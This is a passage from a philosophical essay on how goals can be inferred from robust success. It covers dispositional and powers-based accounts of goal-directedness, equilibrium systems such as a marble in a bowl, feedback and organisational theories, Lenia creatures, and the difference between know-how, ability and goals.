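To apply this to the cat, Tugby adds that the cat must keep certain psychological and physical properties until *t′*. He leaves open which ones, and they are hard to specify. A glass can break without any prior change in its structure, whereas a cat catches a mouse by constantly changing what it sees, expects and does. The properties held fixed must let the cat turn when the mouse turns, but still prevent the salmon from tempting it again. A theory meant to explain goals cannot define these properties as whatever makes the cat go after the mouse, because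 that would assume the goal it is trying to explain.

### Antidotes and mimics

Lewis's analysis also fails when something outside the object stops the disposition from appearing without changing the object. Alexander Bird's 1998 example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass. The pile is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction, but boron rods in the pile absorb the radiation and prevent one. According to Bird, the rods do this without altering the pile's intrinsic properties. Philosophers in this debate call such an interference an *antidote*.

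Goals have antidotes too. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses and generally wounds its prey instead of killing it. In one of Tugby's versions, the prey casts unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. Nothing about the bird changes when it attacks, so Lewis's condition is satisfied, yet the bird does not kill its prey. Similarly, a decoy can divert a homing missile that is working perfectly.

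A *mimic* produces the response without the disposition. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man nearby who hates the noise so much that he would come and tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile.

Tugby suggests that we can also treat Ehring's bird as a case of mimicry. The bird reliably wounds any prey that appears, so it behaves as if its goal were to wound, although by hypothesis its goal is to kill. Scheffler made a similar point about the cat, which would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.

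The bird example is less convincing than the dish example. We know that the dish is not fragile because we know about the man, but we know that the bird's goal is to kill only because the example stipulates it. A system-property theorist can ask what the bird would do if an attack were about to go better than usual and kill the prey. For a bird whose goal is to wound, this would be a perturbation, and it would pull back. If the bird goes through with the attack, or returns to finish off a wounded animal, wounding was only the usual result of its attempts. The example is therefore a problem for a definition that uses one counterfactual, but not obviously for one that uses many, although the theorist would still have to say which counterfactuals count.

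### Ruling out obstacles

Antidotes seem to require a clause that excludes obstacles. In 1976 Andrew Woodfield, who was not a system-property theorist himself, considered one on Braithwaite's behalf, under which the behaviour would have ended in the goal if no obstacles had been present and nothing essential had been absent. In the cat example, the missing mouse is something essential and the owner's salmon is an obstacle.

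The difficulty is defining an obstacle. Nobody could list everything that might come between a cat and a mouse. But if an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, then, as Tugby objects, the clause is trivially true, because it means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. The same would be true of a stone lying beside the hole, if we count its lack of legs as an obstacle.

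Requiring ideal conditions does not help either, as another of Scheffler's examples shows. A dog trapped in a cave paws at the door. Tugby supposes that it is freezing outside, so that if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and decide to stay. The cold makes the conditions non-ideal only if the dog's goal is to leave. To apply the requirement, we would therefore already have to know the goal that it was supposed to define.

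These problems matter less for step 2 than for the definition. Someone who only wants to predict what a system will do can state the range of conditions their prediction covers and make no claim about other conditions. But that does not tell us what having a goal is, because a system can have a goal even in conditions where it always fails to reach it.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offered a different solution in 2008, which Tugby counts among the more promising recent proposals. On their account, something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. Suppose a mouse might come out of the hole in 100 equally likely ways. In 3 of them the owner intervenes with salmon, in 20 the mouse is too quick, and in the other 77 the cat catches it. The cat is then disposed to catch the mouse, even if it actually fails. The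 account also allows dispositions to come in degrees, as plasticity and persistence do. Some philosophers explain ability in a similar way.

This account of dispositions has two weaknesses as an account of goals. It cannot cover systematic failure, since the machine with a *k* of 2.5 succeeds in none of the cases. And, as with the heater, the proportion of successes depends on how finely we divide the cases. One of Barbara Vetter's several objections to the account is that it too risks becoming trivial. It would be trivial if "suitable" meant whatever proportion gives the right answer for the disposition in question, because we would have to know which dispositions a thing has before we could apply the account. Fixing one proportion for everything would avoid this, but it would exclude hunters that usually miss.

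### Goals as powers

Even a flawless clause about obstacles would not satisfy Tugby, because he also wants to know what makes the counterfactuals true. The dog would go out if the door opened, and the natural explanation is that it has the goal of getting out. If so, a theory that defines the goal by the counterfactual has the explanation backwards.

A reductionist can answer this for simple systems without mentioning a goal. If someone opened a window, the heating would come on because a metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools and closes a circuit. Nobody can give such an explanation for a dog in any detail, but this may be only because dogs are complicated. Tugby concedes that he cannot rule out a reductive answer, so his argument only gives a reason to look for an alternative.

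The alternative begins with *powers*, which are dispositions understood as real properties that we cannot reduce to facts about what would happen. On this view, a glass's fragility explains why it would break if struck. Tugby proposes that, at least in many cases, for a complex system to be goal-directed is for it to have a plastic and persistent power, meaning one that the system could exercise from different starting points and find ways to exercise despite obstacles. The goal is whatever the power is a power to bring about.

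If goal-directedness is a disposition, an agent can have a goal it never reaches, just as a cat can have the power to catch mice when no mouse is in sight. Tugby also distinguishes latent from active goal-directedness. A missile in storage is only latently goal-directed, and it becomes actively so after launch. Similarly, a dozing cat already has the power that a mouse would activate, while in a cat crouching at a mouse hole that power is already active.

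Tugby spells this out with an account by Nick Kroll (2017). When something activates a disposition, either the outcome occurs at once or a process directed at the outcome begins. If that process continued without interruption, the outcome would occur. "Without interruption" closely resembles Woodfield's clause about obstacles, but Kroll can use it without circularity because he is stating a consequence of directedness, not defining it. An observer still has to decide whether a process that stopped before the outcome was interrupted or would have stopped there anyway.

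### How a power can be directed at something that never happens

On the powers view, the cat's power is directed at a catch that may never happen. Tugby considers three accounts of how this is possible.

George Molnar held that physical powers, like thoughts, have *intentionality*, the feature that makes a thought about something. A thought can be about a unicorn although there are no unicorns, and Molnar's view would similarly explain how a power can be directed at something that never happens. But it also implies that an electron's charge has intentionality. Most philosophers explain thoughts about unicorns by the thinker's ability to represent things, which electrons presumably lack. Another objection is that thinking about something need not involve any tendency to bring it about, whereas a power tends to produce its outcome once something activates it.

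Molnar's defenders can point out that both thoughts and powers may be indefinite. Someone can think of a glass as somewhere on the bar without thinking of a particular place, and in some experiments nothing determines in advance where an electron will land. Bird replies that the two cases differ, because the thought leaves out a detail that the thinker could have filled in, while the electron has several definite places where it might land.

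A second account treats directedness as a relation between properties. Fragility stands in this relation to breaking, whether or not any particular glass breaks. But if nothing fragile had ever broken, there might be no property of breaking for fragility to be related to. Tugby (2013), in *Platonic Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who believes in irreducible dispositions should therefore be a Platonist and accept that properties exist even if nothing ever has them.

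This suits the cat, which would be satisfied with any mouse, better than it suits the salmon, which is looking for one particular stream. A Platonist could say that the salmon's power is directed at a general property, that of reaching a stream with a certain smell. But then a different stream with the same smell would fulfil the salmon's goal just as well, and we may or may not want to say that.

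Kroll holds that directedness has no deeper explanation. On this view, for an object to be disposed to break when struck is just for it to be in a state directed at the end that it breaks when struck. Manley and Wasserman have complained that we understand directedness no better than we understand dispositions. Tugby uses Kroll's theory but has some sympathy with this complaint, so he adds Platonic properties to make directedness more intelligible.

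The choice between these accounts makes little difference to inferring a goal from success. The cat can have the same goal under all of them, and no experiment with mice could distinguish them.

### Too many goals and too few

If all powers are directed at ends, as Kroll holds, the solubility of salt is directed at dissolving, but it would be odd to call dissolving a goal of the salt. To avoid this, Tugby counts as goals only the ends of powers that are plastic and persistent. A marble pushed off course does not steer back, so rolling is not its goal. But plasticity and persistence come in degrees, and Tugby is inclined to accept fairly low degrees of both. He acknowledges that if the threshold is low enough, most or all powers might qualify. The realist therefore still faces the system-property theory's problem of where to draw the line. Nancy Cartwright avoids it by treating all powers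 as goal-directed in some sense, but then having a goal no longer distinguishes the falcon from the marble.

Impossible goals cause the opposite problem. Ehring described a man, Smith, whose goal is to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. It seems that nobody can have a power to do that, so Smith has a goal without the corresponding power. The counterfactual definition also fails, because Smith doesn't succeed in any physically possible case.

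Tugby replies that if properties exist even when nothing can have them, a power might be directed at travelling faster than light. Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan had already argued that there are dispositions to do impossible things. A car, for example, might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface. But Tugby doubts this extends to logical impossibilities, such as proving a false mathematical conjecture. He suggests we might need a separate kind of goal-directedness for these, one that comes from an agent's intentions. Intentions seem the more natural explanation for Smith as well. But if they can supply goals without powers, the theory no longer covers all goals, and Tugby admits the result would be less unified.

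The overshooting machine is a harder case than he allows. He says a system can keep a power even when something inside it always interferes, so we could say that the machine has the power to reach the light and that its excessive corrections are an internal antidote. But we could also say that it has a power to swing ever more widely around the light, which it exercises perfectly. Reducing *k* to 1.5 would make it reach the light, but the realist needs some reason to say that this releases a power the machine already had rather than giving it a new one.

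### Success as evidence of a power

For a realist, success is an effect of the power, so step 3 becomes an inference from an effect to its cause. Mimics can produce the same effect without the power, and finks and antidotes can prevent it when the power is present. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether we have ruled out these alternatives, and a long run of successes may not do that. If we struck a hundred styrofoam dishes in front of the man who hates the noise, they would all break, but we would learn more about whether they are fragile by striking one in an empty room.

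Tests that vary the surroundings are useful because most mimics depend on something in those surroundings. Reverse finks need a different precaution, since the test itself triggers them. An electrician can use a detector that senses a live wire without touching it. Similarly, we could watch the cat before releasing any mice, to see whether it keeps its eyes on the hole or stays there even when it could lie somewhere more comfortable.

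Behaviour that fails to reach a target can also be evidence about an agent's goals. The overshooting machine has never reached the light, but its corrections always start toward the light and are larger when the machine is farther away. If we move the light to the other side, the corrections reverse. This pattern is better evidence that the light affects the machine's behaviour than a single lucky collision would be, but it doesn't establish whether reaching the light is the goal.

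The realist also can't attribute every failure to an unknown antidote, or we could credit the stone beside the mousehole with the goal of catching mice. An appeal to an antidote needs independent support, ideally from an experiment that removes the suspected interference. If Ehring's bird kills its prey on overcast days, when there are no shadows, its earlier failures are no longer evidence against the goal of killing. A comparable experiment on the tadpoles would block the effects of ivermectin after the face had become deformed. If the tadpole then developed a normal face, this would suggest that the drug had been suppressing a power the tadpole still had. If the face stayed abnormal, the drug might have destroyed the power, or the tadpole might never have been able to correct that kind of defect.

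## Physical systems that return to a state without aiming at it

A marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls down, overshoots the lowest point a few times and stops there. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back. It reaches one target from many starting points and recovers from disturbances, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. A pendulum also returns to its lowest point after gusts of wind push it. If having a goal is just being disposed to succeed in this way, these cases threaten step 3 directly, because the marble seems to have the disposition without the goal. If a goal is only the best explanation of the success, the marble shows that a curved surface and some friction can explain it too.

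Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. The water content of blood also tends towards an equilibrium, and most people are happy to call its regulation goal-directed, so not every such system is a counterexample. The language of physics doesn't separate the cases either. According to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel argued that physicists can state classical mechanics in teleological terms as well. For instance, a hanging chain takes the shape that minimises its potential energy. An account of goal-directedness that excludes the marble has to identify something that goal-directed systems have and the marble lacks.

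### Variables that could have varied independently

Nagel's general definition, on which a change in one part causes others to make up for it, lets the marble in. When someone pushes the marble up the side, its position changes, and the force pulling it back changes as a result. His extra condition, orthogonality, is meant to exclude it. Two variables are orthogonal if, within limits, any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the other. For a marble of mass *m* at a small distance *x* from the lowest point of a round bowl of radius *r*, the force along the slope is roughly

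F = −*mgx*/*r*

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Once the marble is in a certain place, only one force is possible. By contrast, no law of physics prevents a heater from being off in a room at 16 °C. The heater's output follows the temperature only because somebody wired a thermostat to it. Similarly, a missile's rudder could point anywhere whatever the target did, and a bacterium without working receptors would tumble regardless of the chemicals around it. So the condition seems to exclude the marble and keep the other three.

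Okasha calls the independence requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau shows that its effect depends on which variables must be independent. If any two will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band that changes length with temperature meets the requirement, because temperature and gravity are independent. But it is no more goal-directed than an ordinary pendulum. If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, as there are when the kidneys and muscles regulate the blood's water content, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob towards the lowest point. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the blood, because the kidneys and muscles each respond to its water content and not to each other.

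Perhaps a system is goal-directed only if the laws of nature alone don't make its response depend on the disturbance. Nagel proposed this condition, which allows dependence that the system itself brings about. A thermostat, for example, works by making the heat supplied depend on the heat lost. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed.

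Bedau replies that we can take a bowl apart too. If we smash it, moving the marble no longer produces a force towards its old resting place. Gravity alone does not return marbles to any particular place, so the bowl's structure contributes to the balance just as the governor's does. This seems decisive against Nagel's wording. Requiring that the parts survive disconnection, as a governor's do, would rule out a bowl that has to be smashed, but not one made of hinged panels that someone could fold flat and put up again.

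Mayr had a similar difficulty. He set aside *teleomatic* processes, such as a rock falling or hot iron cooling, because they reach their ends simply by following laws of nature. Nagel objected, as Okasha reports, that applying this test consistently would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

To test whether marbles and pendulums lack goals because they are too simple, Bedau imagines a very complicated pendulum. It hangs from a balloon by a rubber band and swings above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the band's temperature depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of its motion are complex and indirect, but it still isn't trying to do anything. A thermostat is far simpler and has a much better claim to a goal.

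### Negative feedback

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed a more specific requirement than complexity. They held that the error, the remaining difference between the system's state and the target, must control what the system does. Thermostats and homing missiles clearly meet this requirement. So does a bacterium climbing a chemical gradient, since its own movement changes the concentration it responds to. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control, where the driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses a button to make that speed the system's goal.

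The marble seems to have nothing like this, but it is hard to say why by looking at its motion. Near the bottom of the bowl, its acceleration is approximately

*a* = −*px* − *qv*

where *x* is its distance from the lowest point, *v* is its velocity, and *p* and *q* are positive constants for the slope and the friction. Now suppose we build a small motorised cart with sensors for distance and speed, and program it to accelerate by −*px* − *qv*. On a flat table, it will move just as the marble does. The cart measures its error, while the marble merely has one. This is a difference in mechanism, and we could reveal it by cutting the wire from the cart's sensors. But Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to classify behaviour without looking inside the object.

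They had another way to exclude the marble, because they counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was *active*, meaning the object itself supplied the energy. The cart has a battery, whereas the marble's energy comes from whoever lifted it. This requirement also works for missiles and bacteria, but less well for simple regulators. In a toilet tank, the rising water lifts a float that shuts the valve. The water supplies the energy, yet the float is a standard example of negative feedback.

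In 1950, the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purposeful behaviour as too broad. They had defined it, roughly, as behaviour that one may interpret as directed at a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. Taken literally, this includes a firework that lands on a shed. Taylor thought that real purpose requires a desire for the outcome and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that purpose can be a scientific notion only if observers can recognise it from behaviour, and that scientists should study people and machines by the same methods. Their reply gives a reasonable rule about evidence, but it doesn't narrow the definition. Requiring feedback does narrow it, but then the marble and the cart are again a problem.

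According to Okasha, Mayr had a different complaint, that feedback merely makes a goal-directed process more precise and that the essential thing is a mechanism that starts it. Okasha himself objects that feedback alone can't account for goals that don't exist, as when a salmon is looking for a stream that has dried up. The salmon can't get feedback from that stream, though it may get some from the water it is swimming in.

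### Whether the outcome does any good

Bedau concludes that no condition on a system's causal organisation will solve the problem. He suggests that the marble differs from a woodpecker searching for grubs or an engine's governor because its return to the bottom need not benefit anyone. The search benefits the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau tests this by adding a benefit without changing the motion. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like object, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble rolls as it did before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system. He argues that being part of a larger and more complex system doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having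 a goal.

On his account, X benefits Y only if Y has interests of its own, independent of how much anyone else values Y, and X promotes those interests or partly constitutes them. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water keeps a vortex going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the vortex, because the vortex has no interests. He therefore counts the bacterium as goal-directed because food is good for it, and thermostats and missiles as goal-directed because they serve people's interests.

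Bedau considers the objection that the account is circular, because some philosophers explain what is good for a thing in terms of its natural ends. He replies that other theories of value are available, and that two notions can be informative even if each helps to explain the other. He also denies that the account makes goals subjective. If observers project value onto the world, they project goals too, but whether a plant is flourishing looks like an ordinary empirical question.

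These replies are fair, but the marble organ doesn't quite show what Bedau needs. Adding a benefit clearly gives the marble a function, but the goal of keeping balance belongs to the creature. The account also has trouble with goals that do no good. The weapon that homes in on innocent people may benefit nobody, but it still turns when they turn. Bedau admits that his suggestion needs qualification, and he could require only that such behaviour usually be beneficial. But then whether the weapon has a goal would depend on its history or on what others of its kind do, neither of which affects how this one steers.

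In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) defend a related view that deals better with harmful behaviour. They hold that goal-directed action must be able to go right or wrong for a living thing. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, which they encounter when a blood vessel is damaged, rather than to the injury itself. Clotting can go wrong by starting when it shouldn't and blocking an artery, or by failing to start when someone is bleeding. A harmful clot is therefore still part of a goal-directed activity. By contrast, a marble that sticks halfway down a dirty bowl has made no mistake, and a missile that hits the wrong ship has gone wrong only by the standards of the people who fired it.

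### Behaviour that keeps the system in existence

Bedau relies on the idea that a plant has interests and a vortex has none, but leaves it to a theory of value to explain why. *Organisational* accounts offer an explanation. An organism needs a constant supply of energy, and its parts produce and maintain one another. The heart pumps blood that the liver and lungs need, and the heart also depends on them. Outcomes matter to the organism because its survival depends on them.

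Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend this to behaviour. In an animal with a nervous system, they argue, what has to be maintained includes a web of interdependent habits and skills as well as a body. Particular goals are means to further goals, which lead up to maintaining the whole. They set three requirements:

1. The goal shapes the behaviour from its beginning. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking towards it all along.
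2. The behaviour compensates for perturbations, or would if there were any, and changes strategy when it meets an obstacle.
3. The behaviour ends in a way that reflects success or failure. After success, the agent moves on. After failure, it tries again, usually differently, or gives up and does something else that makes sense given its other goals.

Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She looks in the fridge and the pantry, tries a shop, finds the drink in a café, and then goes back to look for the glass. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating its cycle fails the third requirement.

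The marble also fails this test, since nothing follows from whether it reaches the bottom. A thermostat that fails to keep a house warm is not itself harmed, which Barandiaran and Rama regard as typical of machines. A missile does even worse, because hitting its target destroys it. A bacterium swimming towards food does help to keep itself alive, although it is doubtful that it could give up one goal for another as the party guest might.

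In their theory of agency, *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) similarly note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all remain stable, but that a thermostat's purpose comes from its users and an organism's from its own organisation. Self-maintenance can't be enough to give a system its own purpose, because a candle flame also helps to maintain itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish organisms from such cases by adding that an organism produces its own components and actively separates itself from its surroundings.

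Organisms whose goals don't preserve them are harder cases for this view. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so swimming upstream preserves neither the fish nor its habits. Hill and colleagues also mention self-sacrifice as a reason not to tie every goal to survival. A defender could require only that the system maintain itself in general. But this would allow an organism to have any goal at all, so we could use self-maintenance to decide whether something can have goals, but not to work out what they are. Appealing to the survival of the species would be awkward too, since organisational accounts are meant to ground goals in how an organism works now instead of in its evolutionary history.

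### Accepting the marble

One could accept that the marble is goal-directed instead of looking for a better restriction. Tugby thinks that thermostats are arguably goal-directed, and that the water and rock cycles might well be. If goal-directedness comes in degrees, the term could apply to almost every process and still be useful, just as temperature is useful even though everything has one. This would answer Nagel's fear that such a broad term would be useless.

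An *attractor* is a state or set of states towards which a system converges from a range of starting points, called its *basin*. For the marble, the attractor is rest at the lowest point, and the basin is the inside of the bowl. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen proposed in 2023 that a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) report in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* that he derives plasticity and persistence from this definition. Because a ball in a bowl doesn't look goal-directed, he restricts goals to systems far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which need a flow of energy to stay as they are. Bacteria meet this condition, and a heated room in winter presumably does too. The restriction does not follow from the mathematics of attractors and has to be added separately.

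If a system's goals are the states that are attractors for it, then the machine that overshoots a light has the goal of reaching the light only when *k*, the size of each correction relative to the distance, is between 0 and 2. A machine with a *k* of 1.99 would have this goal and one with a *k* of 2.01 would not, although their first few corrections would look almost identical. It is hard to believe that so small a difference determines whether a machine has a goal.

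Barandiaran and Rama also use attractors to describe goals, but they deny that being an attractor is enough. If the goal is wherever the system ends up, no system can fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing is to die. Ordinary attractors also don't disappear once a system reaches them, whereas the goal of having a drink disappears once someone has had one. The point about failure is slightly too strong, since on this theory a system can still fail if something knocks it out of its basin of attraction. But it can't fail because of the way it works. As Bedau notes, a defective system would count as directed at the wrong state. A faulty thermostat that holds a room at 30 °C would have 30 °C as its goal, even if its owner wanted a different temperature.

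Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, accept the wide class more wholeheartedly. On their *field theory*, goal-directed things are guided from outside by a *field*, a larger physical structure that influences smaller things anywhere within it. Examples include the nutrient gradient around a bacterium, the sound that guides a homing torpedo to a ship, and even an advertising campaign. Because the field extends over a wide area, it can still guide something that has been knocked off course. Babcock and McShea therefore treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition.

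In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea illustrate this with dung beetles, which use polarised light from the sky to leave a dung heap in a straight line. When experimenters blocked the beetles' view of the sky with shields, the beetles could no longer find their way from the heap. On this theory, a rock falling down a well is also goal-directed, though only minimally, because gravity guides it to the bottom. The same must be true of the marble. The rock lacks *agency*, which requires guiding fields inside the thing. A bacterium has a little agency, and a person has much more.

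The drawback of this view is clearest in Babcock and McShea's example of a swimmer who is carried out to sea by a rip current even though she is swimming against it. They say that her movement out to sea is goal-directed but not an exercise of her agency. Yet someone watching from the beach to work out what she is trying to do should conclude that her goal is to reach the shore. Field theorists can reach the same conclusion, but only by distinguishing what she controls from what the current does. The difference between the marble and the falcon therefore remains, as a difference between being merely goal-directed and having agency.

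### Creatures in an artificial world

Cool and colleagues looked for goal-like behaviour in Lenia, an artificial world made of a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, a fixed rule raises or lowers each cell's value based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Some starting patterns hold together and travel across the grid. Researchers call these patterns creatures, although the same rule applies to every cell, whether or not it is part of one.

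Cool and colleagues disturbed four such creatures by hiding parts of the grid. A cell near a hidden region averages only the visible cells around it. If these contribute 0.12 to the average and carry 80% of the total weight, the cell uses 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. A hidden region therefore provides no information, unlike a wall or an empty space.

Each of the four simulated creatures started in ten environments, facing in each of 360 directions, and each simulation ran for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions or travel along their edges, with varying success. The most robust, Orbium, began to turn before its body reached the region, because its cells respond to others some distance away. The fourth rarely survived contact for long.

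In a second experiment, they placed a hidden three-by-three-cell square at every position on each creature's body. They counted a creature as recovered if its pattern returned to its normal range of variation, and as dead if it had almost vanished. Others grew explosively or changed into a different pattern. A square on the right flank generally made a creature turn left, and one on the left flank generally made it turn right. Large turns happened only when the creature became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The square positions that caused them were next to positions where the creature died or failed to recover.

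Cool and colleagues attribute the turning to the creature's attractor, which fixes its shape but not its heading. After a disturbance, the creature regains its shape but may travel in a new direction. In three of the creatures, the new direction tended to lead away from the hidden region. Nobody designed or evolved the creatures to do this, and Cool and colleagues do not think the creatures have any internal representation of danger.

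They suggest that the creatures' more fundamental goal is "perhaps" to preserve their form, and they describe the avoidance as "perhaps goal-directed". They criticise Heylighen's restriction because it excludes Lenia, which has no obvious equivalent of energy. They would prefer a single scale, based on attractors and their basins, that includes both their creatures and the ball in a bowl. But they don't offer one, and they leave open whether one is possible.

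It is not very surprising that the creatures recovered their shape, because Cool and colleagues chose stable patterns from an existing catalogue. Their measure of shape is also loose. It compares sorted cell values and ignores the cells' positions, so it could treat two differently arranged patterns as the same, although they report that it reliably separates the outcomes that interested them. The turning is more impressive, but a marble can do something similar. Suppose a marble lies in a circular gutter and a fan blows on it from one side. It rolls some way up the wall and along the gutter, then settles at the bottom again, further from the fan. It has recovered its depth but not its position, and it has moved away from the disturbance. The Lenia creatures' behaviour is much richer, but the experiments don't show that it is different in kind.

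### A boundary that depends on the question

James's test with the card is a better way to distinguish the marble from the bacterium. If we glue a small ridge across one side of the bowl, a marble released gently above it will stop there, like the iron filings pressed against the card. A bacterium that swims into a grain of sand tumbles, sets off in a new direction and may get round it. So the marble can reach the bottom from many starting points but can get past few obstacles. This difference is not absolute, because shaking the bowl will probably get the marble over the ridge, and the bacterium's tumbling is random too. But the bacterium produces its own random movement, and it tumbles less when conditions are improving.

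These differences are real, but they don't all draw the line between goal-directed systems and other systems in the same place. The range of obstacles a system can overcome is a matter of degree, and so is how easily we can disconnect the parts that compensate. Requiring that a system measure its error, or that it maintain itself, gives a sharper line, but thermostats and guided missiles meet only the first requirement.

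Bedau gives three good reasons to reject the view that whether a system has a goal is a matter of convention, and that it has one only if someone takes an interest in where it ends up. On that view, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people. Undiscovered organisms would have no goals, because nobody cares about them. And a marble would acquire a goal as soon as someone wanted it to reach the bottom of the bowl.

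These objections don't affect a more modest kind of convention, in which people choose only which facts about a system make it count as "goal-directed". The facts themselves, such as whether the system measures its error or must act to keep existing, don't depend on anyone's interests. An engineer comparing missiles with thermostats has reason to choose feedback, and a biologist who wants to know what matters to an organism has reason to choose self-maintenance.

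Step 3 is then harder to defend as a definition than as an inference to the best explanation. If having a goal just means succeeding robustly, the marble has a goal, if only to a small degree. But if we infer a goal because it best explains the success, we can exclude the marble, since gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl already explain everything it does. Nobody has such a short explanation for what the falcon does.

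## Know-how and ability without the corresponding goal

A locksmith can open almost any lock. She changes picks when the pins are worn, and if rust has seized the mechanism, she drills it out. Her success is as plastic and persistent as a falcon's, and gravity and friction can't explain it, but she may still have no wish to open your lock.

The marble was a problem for step 3 because it succeeds robustly but seems to have no goals. The locksmith has goals, but opening your front door isn't one of them. An observer who has watched her open fifty locks has seen her only when she wanted a lock open, usually because somebody was paying her. Those successes support the claim that she would open a lock if she set out to. The "if" condition is important, and philosophers who study know-how and ability have tried to say what it should include.

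### Two views of know-how

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then following it. Philosophers took from him the view that knowing how to do something is an ability, and that this ability is a complex disposition. Williams (2008), in *Propositional Knowledge and Know-How*, explains that Ryle called such dispositions "multiple-track" because they can appear in an unlimited variety of ways. A locksmith uses her know-how when she picks a lock, rejects a badly cut key, or stops an apprentice from snapping a pin.

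Ryle's main argument was a regress. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, one must first consider a proposition about how to do it. People can also consider propositions well or badly, since they can pick an irrelevant rule. To do that intelligently, they would first have to consider another proposition, and so on, so nobody would ever start.

*Intellectualists* hold that know-how is knowledge of facts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived this view in 2001. On their analysis, the locksmith knows how to open a lock if there is some method that she knows is a way for her to open it. She must also think of this method under a "practical mode of presentation", which is meant to involve dispositions to act. Without that condition, someone who watched a violinist and thought "that is a way to play" would already know how to play. Stanley and Williamson answered the regress by denying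 that people have to contemplate what they know before using it. Someone who knows that the phone is ringing may pick it up without reflecting.

Williams thinks each side is right about some cases. A visitor who has learned the way to the post office from a reliable passer-by knows how to get there because he knows some facts. Someone who can tell the sex of a day-old chick at a glance, without knowing how he does it, doesn't seem to know the relevant facts.

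Neither view makes a goal part of know-how. Someone can know a fact about how to open a door without wanting to open it. Cath (2019), in *Knowing How*, remarks that he has never dropped a bowling ball on his foot but certainly knows how to. Ryle's followers treat know-how as a disposition to act, but the conditionals that make it up must describe what a person would do if she tried, or something similar. Otherwise they would be false of a locksmith who walks down a street and opens none of the locks she passes.

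### Success when the agent tries

In 2003, Katherine Hawley proposed that someone who knows how to do A in circumstances C would succeed if she tried to do A in C. This explains how people can know how to do things they have never done, such as changing a car wheel.

The reference to circumstances deals with injuries. Stanley and Williamson described a master pianist who loses her arms in an accident. They claimed that she still knows how to play but has lost the ability, so know-how can't be an ability. Hawley's defenders reply that the relevant circumstances are normally ones in which the pianist has arms. She would succeed if she tried in those circumstances, and in that sense she has kept both the know-how and the ability. On this view, know-how can still be lost. Williams discusses a cyclist who loses a leg and whose coordination deteriorates badly during six months of convalescence.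 He would fall off even if he had both legs, so he no longer knows how to ride.

Bengson and Moffett offered a harder case, which Cath reports. Louis knows an algorithm for finding any digit of π, but no human could compute the 10⁴⁶th digit. Louis would have to be superhuman to succeed, and those would not be normal circumstances. If Bengson and Moffett are right, someone can know how to do a thing and still fail whenever he tries, which would put know-how even further from a disposition to reach a target. *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (Ludușan 2020) defends Hawley's condition and argues that the counterexample does not refute it.

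Hawley also argued that succeeding when one tries isn't enough for know-how. Susie likes to annoy Joe and believes that she does it by smoking. She taps on her cigarette box whenever she smokes, and Joe is actually annoyed by the tapping, not the smoke. She would succeed in annoying him if she tried, but it seems wrong to say that she knows how to. Williams suggests that know-how also requires a reliable method, and that the person must be entitled to believe the method will usually work. Susie would describe her method as smoking, which isn't reliable because it would fail if she had no box to tap.

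The locksmith knows how to open your door but doesn't have the goal of opening it. Susie has the goal of annoying Joe and reliably reaches it, but she lacks the know-how. An agent can therefore have a goal without the corresponding know-how, or the know-how without the goal.

### Ability as a rate of success

Even a good cyclist sometimes falls off, so it is too strict to require that an able agent would always succeed. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, proposes a proportion instead, much as Manley and Wasserman do for dispositions. On her basic account, an agent has the ability to do A if and only if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*:

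modal success rate = (situations in which she intends A and does A) / (situations in which she intends A)

The agent's *track record*, the proportion of her actual attempts that succeeded, is only evidence of her modal success rate. An archer who has shot twice and hit twice has a perfect record, but she might miss most of the shots she could have taken.

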